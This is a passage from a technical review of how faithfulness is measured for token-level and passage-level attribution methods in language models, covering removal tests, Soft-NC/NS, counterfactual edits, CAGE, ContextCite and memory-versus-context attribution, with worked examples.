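Under deletion, 18 of the 56 English combinations of model, data set and method had win rates below 50%, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. For several very positive film reviews, the gradient method ranked the word "a" highest, and it scored worse than every random set. But nine of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, and the published confidence intervals for similar results extend about five percentage points each way, so perhaps half of the 18 combinations are no different from random rather than worse.

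With GPT-2 on short film reviews, attention's win rate also varied from 43% to 73% depending on the wording of the instructions. On e-SNLI, GPT-2's accuracy was 31% to 34%, so the attributions there explain predictions about as accurate as random guesses among three answers.

Basu and Chakraborty also tested six other languages. GPT-2 breaks Hindi into 8.1 times as many tokens per character as English, which spreads each word's score over many fragments, yet attention won 65% of comparisons in Hindi and only 16% in French. The French result was partly due to the data, because attention won 38% of comparisons on English reviews translated into French. The 16% figure is also unstable, since GPT-2's attention won 49% on French in a separate test of different cut-offs, also using 20% of tokens.

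A win rate does not measure how close an attribution is to the best possible one. At 92%, four of the 50 random sets preserved the score at least as well as the attribution, so the best of the 50 would match or beat it. ICE has an advantage over F-Fidelity because it tests the model as it is, while F-Fidelity fine-tunes a copy.

### Whether agreement with people predicts faithfulness

On e-SNLI, Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between how faithful an attribution is and how well it matches human markings, which suggests that evaluators can't use the markings as a substitute for removal tests. For each text, they measured the overlap between the attribution's top 20% of tokens and the words that people had marked, and correlated this overlap with the win rate. They tested attention and gradients in GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, using 351 to 493 texts for each correlation. All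 six correlations were between −0.04 and 0.04.

With about 400 texts, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, so a weaker one may exist. Noise in the measurements could also hide a stronger one. The overlap is coarse because a fifth of a 16-token text is only three tokens, and a win rate based on 50 random sets is imprecise for a single text. The correlations were calculated across texts, so they don't show whether the metrics rank methods similarly. In DeYoung and colleagues' results for the same data set, LIME scored higher than attention on both human agreement and comprehensiveness.

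Other comparisons also fail to find a dependable link between agreement with human markings and faithfulness to the model. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) compares models on agreement with human markings and on how well a small part of the network, called a circuit, reproduces the model's behaviour. RoBERTa models had some of the highest agreement but often weak circuits, and several BERT models had the reverse. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) used their toolkit for text classifiers, *EvalxNLP*, to score eight attribution methods on film reviews. DeepLIFT did best on faithfulness, SHAP on agreement with people and Integrated Gradients on simplicity. The toolkit measures faithfulness by partially disturbing words with random masks instead of deleting them whole.

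These studies show that human agreement is a poor substitute for testing the model. They do not establish that human agreement and faithfulness are unrelated, because they use different models and define faithfulness differently.

### Training classifiers on masked text

Counterfactual training leaves one of a few fixed shares of the text in place, but a removal test may mask any share. BERT-style models are normally pretrained with only about 15% of tokens masked, and they may lose the ability to handle the mask token when fine-tuned for a task. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* therefore proposes training on a wider range of masking rates. The method leaves half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, it draws a rate between 0% and 100% and masks that share of tokens at random.

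The researchers trained RoBERTa this way on 16 data sets. Its accuracy on intact text did not fall, though training took roughly twice as many passes through the data. When every token was masked, the new version was as accurate as always guessing the most common class, while an ordinarily trained RoBERTa was less accurate. The researchers also used a statistical test to compare the network's internal activity on masked test texts with its activity on randomly masked validation texts. The masked test texts consistently passed as familiar only after the new training, although this kind of test can't prove that no inputs are unfamiliar.

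The metric scores an attribution method by masking the 10% of tokens it ranks as most important, recomputing the attribution on the masked text, masking the next 10%, and repeating until every token is masked. The score is the area between the model's performance curve under this masking and its curve under random masking. A positive score means the method did better than random. The table gives results for short film reviews, in percentage points.

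| Method | Ranked by size | Ranked with signs |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one token at a time | 16.6 | 51.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.7 | 31.8 |
| Input×Gradient | 7.1 | −3.7 |

Keeping the signs of the attributions tripled occlusion's score. A signed ranking leaves the words that count against the answer until last, which can make the classifier switch to the opposite label. Beam search, which optimises the masking order directly, scored 56.4. Occlusion and beam search both benefit from using the same mask token as the metric.

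Recomputing the attribution after masking a word helps with words that can replace each other. Once "superb" is masked, for example, the next attribution can give "brilliant" the credit it lacked before. But the metric then evaluates a method over a series of altered texts, not the single list of attribution scores that a user sees. The researchers also believe that their training makes attributions more faithful, but they did not compare it with ordinary training because they consider the metric invalid on a model that has not learned to handle masks.

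### Steerling-8B and two conditions for faithfulness

Guide Labs applied the idea at an earlier stage, pretraining, with Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with eight billion parameters described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). Steerling-8B learned to reconstruct text in which a random share of the tokens was masked, whereas most language models learn to predict the next token. It therefore learned to treat the mask token as a sign that a position holds no information.

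Madsen and colleagues define a faithful attribution by two conditions, which apply to a stated set of changes to the input:

- Agreement: the scores predict the effect of each change on the output, within a stated tolerance.
- Validity: the model's training included inputs changed in this way.

Suppose two words have scores of 2 and 1, and masking both lowers the output by 3.5. The scores predict a drop of 3, so the error is 0.5, which counts as agreement if the tolerance is at least that large. Deleting words from an ordinary model's input violates the second condition, even if the scores predict the result well.

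Agreement resembles infidelity and sensitivity-n. Like them, it fails when words can replace each other, unless the evaluator allows a large error or considers only single words. An attribution may therefore be faithful for one set of changes to the text and unfaithful for another, so calling it faithful means little without specifying the changes and the allowed error.

Steerling-8B's token scores come from Integrated Gradients, with the mask token as the baseline. Madsen and colleagues say the model saw the path from the mask to the real token in training, but this seems true only of the two ends. Training used whole tokens and whole masks, and the points between them are numerical blends that match no text. The paper's four interpretability metrics test the model's internal concepts, such as whether it detects the right topics, but not the token scores. An evaluator could test the scores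 by masking tokens and comparing the resulting drops in the model's output with the scores. The masked inputs would be familiar to the model from training.

The loss in ability appears moderate. Steerling-8B's average score on standard benchmarks was within about 10% of the scores of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training.

### Models that are already in use

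Neither method can explain a decision that an existing model has made. Fine-tuning on masked text changes the weights and so produces a different model. As Madsen and colleagues point out, two models with indistinguishable accuracy can have contradictory attributions for the same input, so an explanation of the new model may be wrong for the original. People who can access a model only through its provider cannot retrain it.

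Most current language models predict the next token and have no trained mask token to replace removed words. Basu and Chakraborty tested other substitutes with GPT-2 on 100 short film reviews. Attention's win rate was 59.8% when they deleted tokens, but 12.9% when they replaced them with an unknown-word symbol and 13.4% with a padding symbol. They attribute the low rates to degenerate output. If the output barely varied, many comparisons would have been ties, which ICE counts as losses.

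*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* suggests two ways to extend masking to such models. Developers could mask random tokens during further training, or an evaluator could tell an instruction-following model in the prompt that some of the text has been redacted. The second option does not change the model's weights, but the paper does not test whether the model treats a redacted word as absent or uses the redaction itself as a clue.

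For an unmodified model, Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two kinds of removal, comparing each with the removal of random sets of words, and treating any disagreement as uncertainty about the attribution. Agreement is better evidence than one score, but it doesn't prove that the attribution is valid. Deletion and infill both discard 80% of the original text, so they can share errors that a test removing less text would avoid.

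## Scoring token attributions for generated text

A classifier returns one set of class probabilities for a text, but a language model computes a new probability distribution over its vocabulary for each token it generates. A 200-token response therefore has 200 output distributions, and every generated token except the last is also an input to later steps. Before testing an attribution, an evaluator has to decide which of these outputs the attribution explains and which tokens can receive a score.

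### One token, a span or the whole response

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive a score, most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", because those words help to predict the next one. If only the prompt can receive a score and the earlier French words stay fixed, most of the credit goes to "black". A third option is to explain the whole translation, using the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

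log P(y | x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y is the response.

Confusing these options can lead to a wrong diagnosis. Suppose a summary contains a false statement, and its attribution falls mostly on the summary's preceding words. A developer might conclude that the source document did not influence the statement, but the attribution only explains how the model predicted the next word. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy.

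Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to a small language model's answers to 120 short questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution, the question received 25%, and the rest went to the system prompt and formatting tokens. Holding the earlier tokens fixed changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, and the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.63 with the old one. Attributing the same token's probability and its log-probability produced rankings with a correlation of 0.47.

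Under Nguyen's rule for evaluation, the evaluator must change only the tokens that can receive a score, keep the others fixed, and measure the same quantity that the attribution explains. For a whole response, the evaluator computes the probability of the original response given the altered prompt, without generating a new response.

In tests that followed this rule for single tokens, Integrated Gradients beat random rankings on 91% of targets for deletion and 78% for insertion. However, its scores often violated completeness, meaning they did not add up to the change in output. The tested model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and the selection can switch abruptly along the path that Integrated Gradients follows. The size of the resulting error was only weakly related to the deletion and insertion results, so checking completeness would have been a poor substitute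 for these tests.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* explains the whole response without deleting any prompt tokens. It scores a token by comparing the response's probability under the actual prompt with its average probability over every token that could fill the same position. The average weights each token by how likely it is given the rest of the prompt. If the response has a probability of 0.08 with the actual token and 0.02 on average, the token's score is ln(0.08/0.02), or 1.39. As with inpainting in images, a token that the rest of the prompt makes predictable gets a score near zero even if the model relies on it.

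### Soft-NC and Soft-NS

Ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat all the selected words alike. The soft versions from *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, called Soft-NC (normalised soft comprehensiveness) and Soft-NS (normalised soft sufficiency), use each word's score to set how much of its information to remove or keep. They were designed for classifiers, and Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, adapted them to generated text. The metrics act on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. For one generated token, the procedure is:

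1. Run the model on the full prompt and record the probabilities of all possible next tokens.
2. For Soft-NS, keep each number in token i's embedding with probability sᵢ, which is the token's attribution score on a scale from 0 to 1. Set the other numbers to zero. For Soft-NC, keep each number with probability 1 − sᵢ.
3. Run the model on the masked prompt and measure how far the next-token probabilities have moved.
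4. Set every embedding to zero and measure the distance again, to get a reference value.

Zhao and Shan first tried measuring the drop in the probability of the chosen token. With such a large vocabulary, masking often reduced that probability almost to zero, which made the drops uninformative. They therefore used the Hellinger distance, which compares the whole distributions P and Q:

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) × √( Σᵥ (√pᵥ − √qᵥ)² )

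It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If H₀ is the distance for the all-zero input, the two scores are:

Soft-NS = max(0, H₀ − H_kept) / H₀

Soft-NC = H_removed / H₀

Higher scores are better for both Soft-NS and Soft-NC, while lower scores are better for ordinary sufficiency. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, with probabilities of 0.64 and 0.36 for the full prompt. Keeping the high-scored information changes them to 0.36 and 0.64, a distance of 0.2. If H₀ is 0.5, Soft-NS is (0.5 − 0.2)/0.5, or 0.6. If removing the high-scored information gives a distance of 0.4, Soft-NC is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

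For longer responses, Zhao and Shan scored every fifth token and averaged the results. They compared their attribution method, ReAGent, with seven others on six models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. ReAGent had the best average in 17 of 18 comparisons. It scores tokens by replacing random parts of the prompt and recording the drop in the target token's probability, so it resembles the metrics used to evaluate it. *Noiser* (2025) later added Soft-NC and Soft-NS together to get one faithfulness score.

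### Equal numbers of words: π-Soft-NC and π-Soft-NS

Because the scores serve as probabilities, their average determines how many words each metric keeps or removes. In a 100-word prompt, Soft-NS keeps about 60 words for an attribution with an average score of 0.6 and about 30 for one with an average of 0.3. Soft-NC also removes twice as many words for the attribution with the higher average, so that attribution has an advantage on both metrics. This can happen even when two attributions give the features the same ranking and relative importance, as (0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15) do.

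In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) measured the effect on film reviews with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Their own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention, while Value Zeroing measures the effect of setting one token's internal representation to zero.

| Attribution | Expected words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
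|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

On Soft-NS, random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM, and the method that kept the fewest words came last.

The corrected metrics, π-Soft-NC and π-Soft-NS, first give every attribution the same average, π. They do this by raising each of the m scores to a power α that satisfies:

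(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

If π is 0.6, the attribution (0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3) already has the right average, so α is 1. For (0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15), α is about 0.41, and the scores become roughly (0.72, 0.65, 0.57, 0.46). Both attributions then keep the same number of words, but the second is flatter than the first. An evaluator should therefore put the attributions on a common scale before applying the correction.

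Huang and Chan repeated the test for 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random maskings for each, and used the area under the resulting curve as the score.

### Recomputed or fixed attention

Masking a word removes information from the prompt and can also change what the model attends to. For example, masking "not" might make the model attend more to "good". If the evaluator lets the model recompute its attention, the score includes this shift and reflects how the model would respond to the masked prompt. The evaluator can instead reuse the attention weights from the original run to isolate the effect of the masked words' content. However, this combines a masked prompt with attention weights from the unmasked one, which never happens in normal use.

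Huang and Chan used recomputed attention for their main results, on film reviews, questions about passages and open-ended writing. No single method led on sufficiency. Of the two smaller models, Llama and Mistral, DeepLIFT was narrowly ahead on one, and gradients and Input×Gradient tied for first on the other. Attention came first on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. ReAGent, which had done well on the uncorrected metrics, was second to last on both smaller models, ahead of only the random scores. However, Huang and Chan ran it with a small computing budget.

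Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness (Soft-NC) on all three models, but the evidence for its advantage is weak. Huang and Chan used these same metrics to choose its number of layers for each model and data set. On one of the two smaller models, it drops from first to fourth without BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. It scored 2.40 on BoolQ but between 0.32 and 0.80 on the other four data sets. Soft-NC can exceed 1 when a masked prompt moves the output further than an all-zero one does. On the other smaller model, Grad-ELLM's average was 0.520, compared with 0.517 for DeepLIFT and 0.499 for random scores.

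With fixed attention, Grad-ELLM fell to seventh of nine on comprehensiveness for one of the two smaller models but stayed first for the other. Several methods consistently beat raw attention in this test, which suggests some words receive a lot of attention but contribute little content.

Most methods beat random scores only when π was above 0.5. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the methods ranked the top words badly or the model needed more context to do the task.

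### Disruption and recovery

Removing the same number of tokens for every method also avoids the problem of unequal averages. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) set the embeddings of the K highest-scored tokens to zero and measured the probability of the correct next token. They called the area under the resulting probability curve disruption. Despite the name, a lower score is better, because less of the probability remains. For recovery, they kept the top K tokens and set the embeddings of the rest to zero, so a higher score is better. The total score is recovery minus disruption.

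The table gives totals for Llama 3.1 8B. LTP, Jantsch and colleagues' own method, traces the target token backward through the network. DePass is a related method that works forward.

| Method | Completing facts | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
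| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Attention came close to LTP when the answer was in one part of a passage, but was far behind on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. The random ranking's total should be near 0 if the test covers all values of K evenly, since keeping K random tokens is the same as removing all the others. Its total of 8.6 on factual completions suggests that noise or the choice of K can add several points.

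On film reviews, the random ranking had a disruption of 84.4 and a recovery of 85.9. The model therefore stayed confident in the correct label even when much of the review was missing, which makes it harder for the metric to distinguish between methods. These scores also track the correct token, so when the model's own answer is different, they don't test an explanation of that answer.

Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that zeroed embeddings may be out of distribution. They checked LTP's scores for 1,024 attention heads against direct interventions on those heads and found a correlation of 0.80. This result supports LTP's scores for heads but doesn't validate the removal test for tokens.

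### Counterfactual edits

Another way to avoid unnatural inputs is to rewrite the important words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, trained a second language model as an editor. Their test works as follows:

1. Ask the model under test to label a text, and compute an attribution for why it preferred that label to the runner-up.
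2. Mask the top 10% of tokens and have the editor fill the gaps with text that fits the runner-up label.
3. If the model keeps its original label, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.
4. Average the share of tokens masked over many texts. Lower is better.

The experiments used two versions of Gemma, a language model with two billion parameters: one fine-tuned to classify the texts, and a general one trained to follow instructions. An edited text counted as out of distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of the original texts. The table gives the share of such texts for short film reviews. Each range covers three attribution methods, and the ranges in the first row also cover three editors.

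| Replacement | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|
| Editor's text | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |

For the instruction-following model, rankings of attribution methods agreed well across editors but poorly across other kinds of replacement. The low figures for the fine-tuned model are less reassuring than they look, because fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to changes in style and this model may have become worse at detecting unnatural text.

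On short film reviews, with one of the editors, the fine-tuned model changed its label after an average of 33.5% of tokens were edited when they were selected by gradient size, compared with 44.6% when selected at random and 45.7% when selected by Integrated Gradients, though that method used only five steps along its path. For the instruction-following model, gradient size beat random selection by only about three percentage points, and on news articles no method consistently beat random selection. The 50% limit narrows these differences because a text whose label never changes still counts as 50%.

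The test can be invalid even when the edited text is natural. In "the film is good", the editor can reverse the meaning by changing "is" to "isn't", even if the model based its label on "good". The metric therefore gives high scores to attributions that select words where an edit easily reverses the meaning, as well as to those that select the words the model used. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested only classification, where a change of label is easy to define. For an open-ended response, an evaluator would first have to decide what counts as a different answer.

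### Passing credit through intermediate text

When a model reasons in several steps, the prompt may affect the final answer mainly through sentences the model wrote earlier. Suppose the prompt is "Tom has 3 boxes of 4 pens. He gives away 2." The model writes "He starts with 12 pens" and then "He has 10 left". The last sentence depends on the number of boxes, but the model could have taken the 12 from its previous sentence.

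Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a method called CAGE for such cases. It uses an existing attribution method to score the influence of all earlier text on each generated token or sentence. It then sets negative scores to zero and rescales each row to add up to 1. The pen example might produce this table:

| Generated sentence | "3 boxes of 4 pens" | "gives away 2" | "starts with 12 pens" |
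|---|---|---|---|
| "starts with 12 pens" | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| "has 10 left" | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Direct attribution uses only the prompt's own scores in the last row, so the boxes get 0 and the gift gets 0.3. CAGE passes on the 0.7 that belongs to the intermediate sentence. The boxes get 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the gift gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. If A is a square matrix of these scores for all the text, with zeros in the rows for the prompt, and I is the identity matrix, the total influence over all paths is:

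A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

Walker and Ewetz present this as a simplified description of influence, not a model of the network's calculations. Setting negative scores to zero discards evidence against a sentence. Because each row must add up to 1, the prompt always receives all the credit, even if the model supplied a fact from memory. Walker and Ewetz report that relaxing either rule made the results substantially worse.

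CAGE was tested with five attribution methods, each compared with its direct version, on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with three to eight billion parameters. The tests replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text tokens in order of their attribution scores and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell. The metrics were the area under the deletion curve and a related score called MAS. CAGE did better than the direct versions in all 40 comparisons on two data sets, one about listing facts from the prompt and one with questions that require several steps, and in all 40 on maths problems.

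The improvement averaged 11% on the first two data sets and 16% on maths, but varied widely. The table gives some deletion scores for the larger Qwen model; lower scores are better. Context length probing, as Walker and Ewetz use it, removes sentences and measures the change in the whole output distribution.

| Base method and data | Direct | With CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| ReAGent, multi-step questions | 0.307 | 0.233 |
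| Sentence removal, listing facts | 0.207 | 0.159 |
| Integrated Gradients, multi-step questions | 0.395 | 0.361 |
| Context length probing, listing facts | 0.185 | 0.184 |

### What 40 wins out of 40 establish

The 40 comparisons are not independent, because they come from five attribution methods, two models, two data sets and two metrics, and both metrics score the same removals on the same examples. Counting wins also gives a difference of 0.001 the same weight as one of 0.074. The consistent results are still good evidence that CAGE improves these deletion scores, but without a random ranking for comparison, they don't show whether either version is good in absolute terms.

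How the evaluator treats the intermediate text determines what the scores measure. If "He starts with 12 pens" stays in place and the test measures only the probability of "He has 10 left", removing the sentence about boxes may have little effect, because the 12 is still in the context. If the test measures the probability of the whole response, removing that sentence also makes the 12 less likely, which favors a method that passes credit through the intermediate text. A direct attribution of the last sentence covers only the direct influences on that sentence, so a lower score on the whole-response test does not make it wrong.

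Walker and Ewetz also tested CAGE on the maths problems after inserting irrelevant sentences into the prompts, so they knew which sentences should receive credit. Their coverage score is the share of original sentences that receive between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share, which is the total credit divided by the number of original sentences. CAGE won 17 of these 20 comparisons. However, an attribution can get perfect coverage without using the model. If a prompt has three original sentences and two irrelevant ones, the accepted range is one sixth to one half, so giving all five sentences a score of one fifth is enough. The highest average in the study was 0.635. CAGE's gains may therefore come partly from spreading the credit more evenly.

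None of these tests checks the individual links in the graph. In the pen example, the graph could instead attribute the last sentence directly to the prompt, with 0.63 for the boxes, 0.37 for the gift and nothing for the intermediate sentence. The prompt's final scores and the deletion results would be the same. To test the link, an evaluator could change the 12 in the intermediate sentence to 15, leave the prompt unchanged and let the model continue. If the model then writes that Tom has 13 pens left, it used the intermediate sentence. If it still writes 10, it probably used the prompt instead.

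## Scoring which passages in the prompt mattered

When a language model responds using documents it was given, such as search results or a contract, context attribution scores how much each document, or each sentence in it, contributed to the response. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which finds the passages that led the model to write a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds passages that support the statement. If a model misreads a report and writes that sales fell, although they rose, contributive attribution should highlight the misread sentence, but corroborative attribution may find nothing because no passage supports the claim.

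Deleting a whole sentence usually leaves more natural text than deleting a word, but it can change the meaning of the remaining text. If a text mentions John, then Charlie, then what "he" does at weekends, deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

### Top-k log-probability drop and LDS

Cohen-Wang and colleagues proposed two metrics. For both, the evaluator keeps the original response R and the question Q fixed, deletes passages from the context C, and measures how probable R still is. The top-k log-probability drop removes the k highest-scored passages:

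top-k drop = log P(R | C, Q) − log P(R | C without the top k passages, Q)

Higher is better, as with comprehensiveness. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses all the scores. The evaluator draws random sets of passages to keep, adds up the attribution scores in each set, and computes Spearman's correlation between these sums and the resulting probabilities:

LDS = ρ( sum of the scores of the kept passages, P(R | kept passages, Q) )

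This resembles faithfulness correlation, but it compares ranks and the sets vary in size. Suppose a prompt has passages A, B and C with scores of 5, 3 and 1, and the response has a probability of 0.90 with all three present. The evaluator draws five sets:

| Passages kept | Sum of scores | Rank | Probability of the response | Rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
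| A and C | 6 | 2 | 0.50 | 3 | 1 |
| A | 5 | 3 | 0.40 | 4 | 1 |
| B and C | 4 | 4 | 0.60 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 0.05 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so the LDS is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. The attribution scores A too high. Changing the scores to 3, 5 and 1 puts the sums in the same order as the probabilities and raises the LDS to 1. The top-1 drop also shows this error, since removing A gives a drop of ln(0.90/0.60), or 0.41, and removing B gives 0.59. With k = 2, both attributions lead to removing A and B, so both give a drop of 2.89.

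ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced with these metrics, is much like LIME with passages as the features. It runs the model at least 32 times, each time deleting each passage with a probability of one half, and fits a linear model with most weights set to zero. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences because only two sentences mattered much.

ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out (occlusion applied to passages) on two sets of questions and one set of news summaries. Attention came close with Llama 3 but did poorly with Phi-3-mini. ContextCite has an advantage on LDS because it fits its scores to the same kind of random deletion that LDS uses. Leave-one-out has a similar advantage on the top-1 drop, where by definition no method can beat it.

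Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect ContextCite to fail when several passages contain the same information. Like the direct attribution in the pen example, it can also miss influence that passes through the model's own earlier sentences. They suggest that users set aside a few random deletions and compute the LDS for their own prompt before trusting ContextCite's scores.

### When the model already knows the fact

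*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) describes a case where a passage supports the response but scores near zero. A user asks about a function in an old version of pandas, a data-analysis library, and the prompt includes the correct documentation. If the model learned the same fact in training, deleting the documentation barely changes the answer, so the passage looks irrelevant. The top-k drop and LDS can't reveal this problem because they test scores against the effect of deleting passages, and the near-zero score correctly predicts that deletion will have little effect.

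Trinh and colleagues therefore measure whether the model answers correctly, starting with a base model that has not seen the relevant documents. The gain is its accuracy with all the passages minus its accuracy with none. Two ratios then measure sufficiency and necessity:

sufficiency = (accuracy with only the top k − accuracy with none) / gain

necessity = (accuracy with all − accuracy without the top k) / gain

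Higher is better for both sufficiency and necessity. Suppose accuracy is 50% with no passages, 70% with all of them, 64% with only the top k and 62% without the top k. Using all the passages adds 20 points. The top k alone add 14 points, so sufficiency is 14/20, or 0.7. Removing the top k loses 8 points, so necessity is 8/20, or 0.4. The combined score is the geometric mean of the two, 0.53.

To measure consistency, they fine-tune a copy of the model on documents about the subject and recompute the attributions. They compare the two rankings of passages using rank-biased overlap, which gives most weight to the top positions and is 1 for identical rankings. They argue that a passage that supports the answer should keep its rank after the model learns the same fact.

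Their data set, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Each comes with three passages from the fine-tuning documents and three from documents left out of fine-tuning. When the questions were asked without passages, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B, so the models learned the material.

The study compared ContextCite with three other methods. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and follows the parts that score highest, and TokenShapley compares the model's internal representations of the response and the context. The table gives results for Qwen3 8B with k = 1.

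| Method | Sufficiency | Necessity | Combined | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| AttriBoT | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| ContextCite | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| TokenShapley | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

TracLLM had the best combined score in seven of nine comparisons across three models and three values of k. The older metrics ranked the methods differently, with ContextCite ahead on LDS for every model and data set tested. Some of these older results are puzzling. With Llama on one set of questions, ContextCite had a top-1 drop of 64.2 and AttriBoT had 38.9. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, and no method can have a larger top-1 drop than exact leave-one-out, so either the approximation was poor or the methods did not score the same passages.

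Consistency ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random rankings of six passages would overlap by about 0.32 on average, so some methods kept almost nothing of their original ranking. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the rankings depend on what the model knows. A copy fine-tuned on unrelated documents would have shown how much of the change comes from fine-tuning in general. Some of the accuracy scores also look noisy. With Llama, TokenShapley's sufficiency rose from 0.46 with one passage kept to 0.59 with two, then fell to 0.30 with three.

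Finally, they used each method's scores to guess whether a passage came from the fine-tuning documents. No method was right more than about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But this test used only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any passages. Deleting a passage should have little effect on the answers to such questions, whether or not it came from the fine-tuning documents, so the scores for the two kinds of passage were unlikely to differ much.

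### Whether a low score is a mistake

Cohen-Wang and colleagues anticipated the low scores and consider them correct, though unintuitive. When a model answers from what it learned in training, they want the attribution to credit no passage. On this view, the consistency measure penalises a method for correctly giving a lower score to a passage that matters less to the fine-tuned model.

The reply holds if the user wants to know whether removing the passage would have changed the response. A user who wants evidence for checking the response needs corroborative attribution, and could lose that evidence by discarding low-scoring passages.

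However, a low score does not show that the answer came from memory. Memory and the passage can each be enough to produce the answer, just as two features can each be enough to produce an output. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested where answers came from by replacing a value, such as a date, with a false one throughout the passages and asking the question again. They counted an answer as coming from the passages if it contained the false value and from memory if it contained the original. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 claims, but it gave the false value for 191 of them when shown the edited passages.

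They then tested whether attribution scores could identify which answers came from the model's memory rather than the passages. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random answer from memory above a random answer from the passages, so 0.5 is chance. On Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite reached 0.507 and leave-one-out 0.541. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the passages at the exact position of the disputed value did better, averaging 0.79 over six models. But this comparison mostly detects what the model knows, and among claims that Qwen2.5-7B already knew, its AUROC was only 0.65. Checking whether a passage entails the answer, a common way to verify citations, did no better than chance.

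The false value also creates a conflict between the passage and the model's memory that is absent from normal use. If the model repeats a false date, the passage has overridden its memory, but this does not show which one it relies on when the two agree. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) treats the outputs as indistinguishable in that case and looks for traces of memorised text in the model's internal activity. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) build examples where the model has access to only one of the two sources. This gives clear labels but leaves out cases where both are available.

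### Models reachable only through an API

Many models are available only through an API, which accepts a prompt and returns a response. The top-k drop and LDS require the probability of the original response under an altered prompt. Some APIs also return token probabilities, and *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses them to compute the top-k drop for commercial models. If an API returns only text, the evaluator has to generate a new response from the altered prompt and measure how much it differs from the original.

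*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways to measure the difference between the original response and the new one. One is the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings. BERTScore matches the words of the two texts by their embeddings. BARTScore uses a second language model to compute how probable the original response is given the new one. An entailment model estimates whether one text follows from the other.

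On news summaries, an attribution generally did best when the evaluator measured the difference the same way the attribution method did. Attributions computed from log-probabilities did well on all three measures tested, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probabilities where they are available. BERTScore gave the results closest to those from log-probabilities. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, more judged the BERTScore attributions faithful than the log-probability ones, but these judgments are evidence of how plausible the attributions are rather than how faithful.

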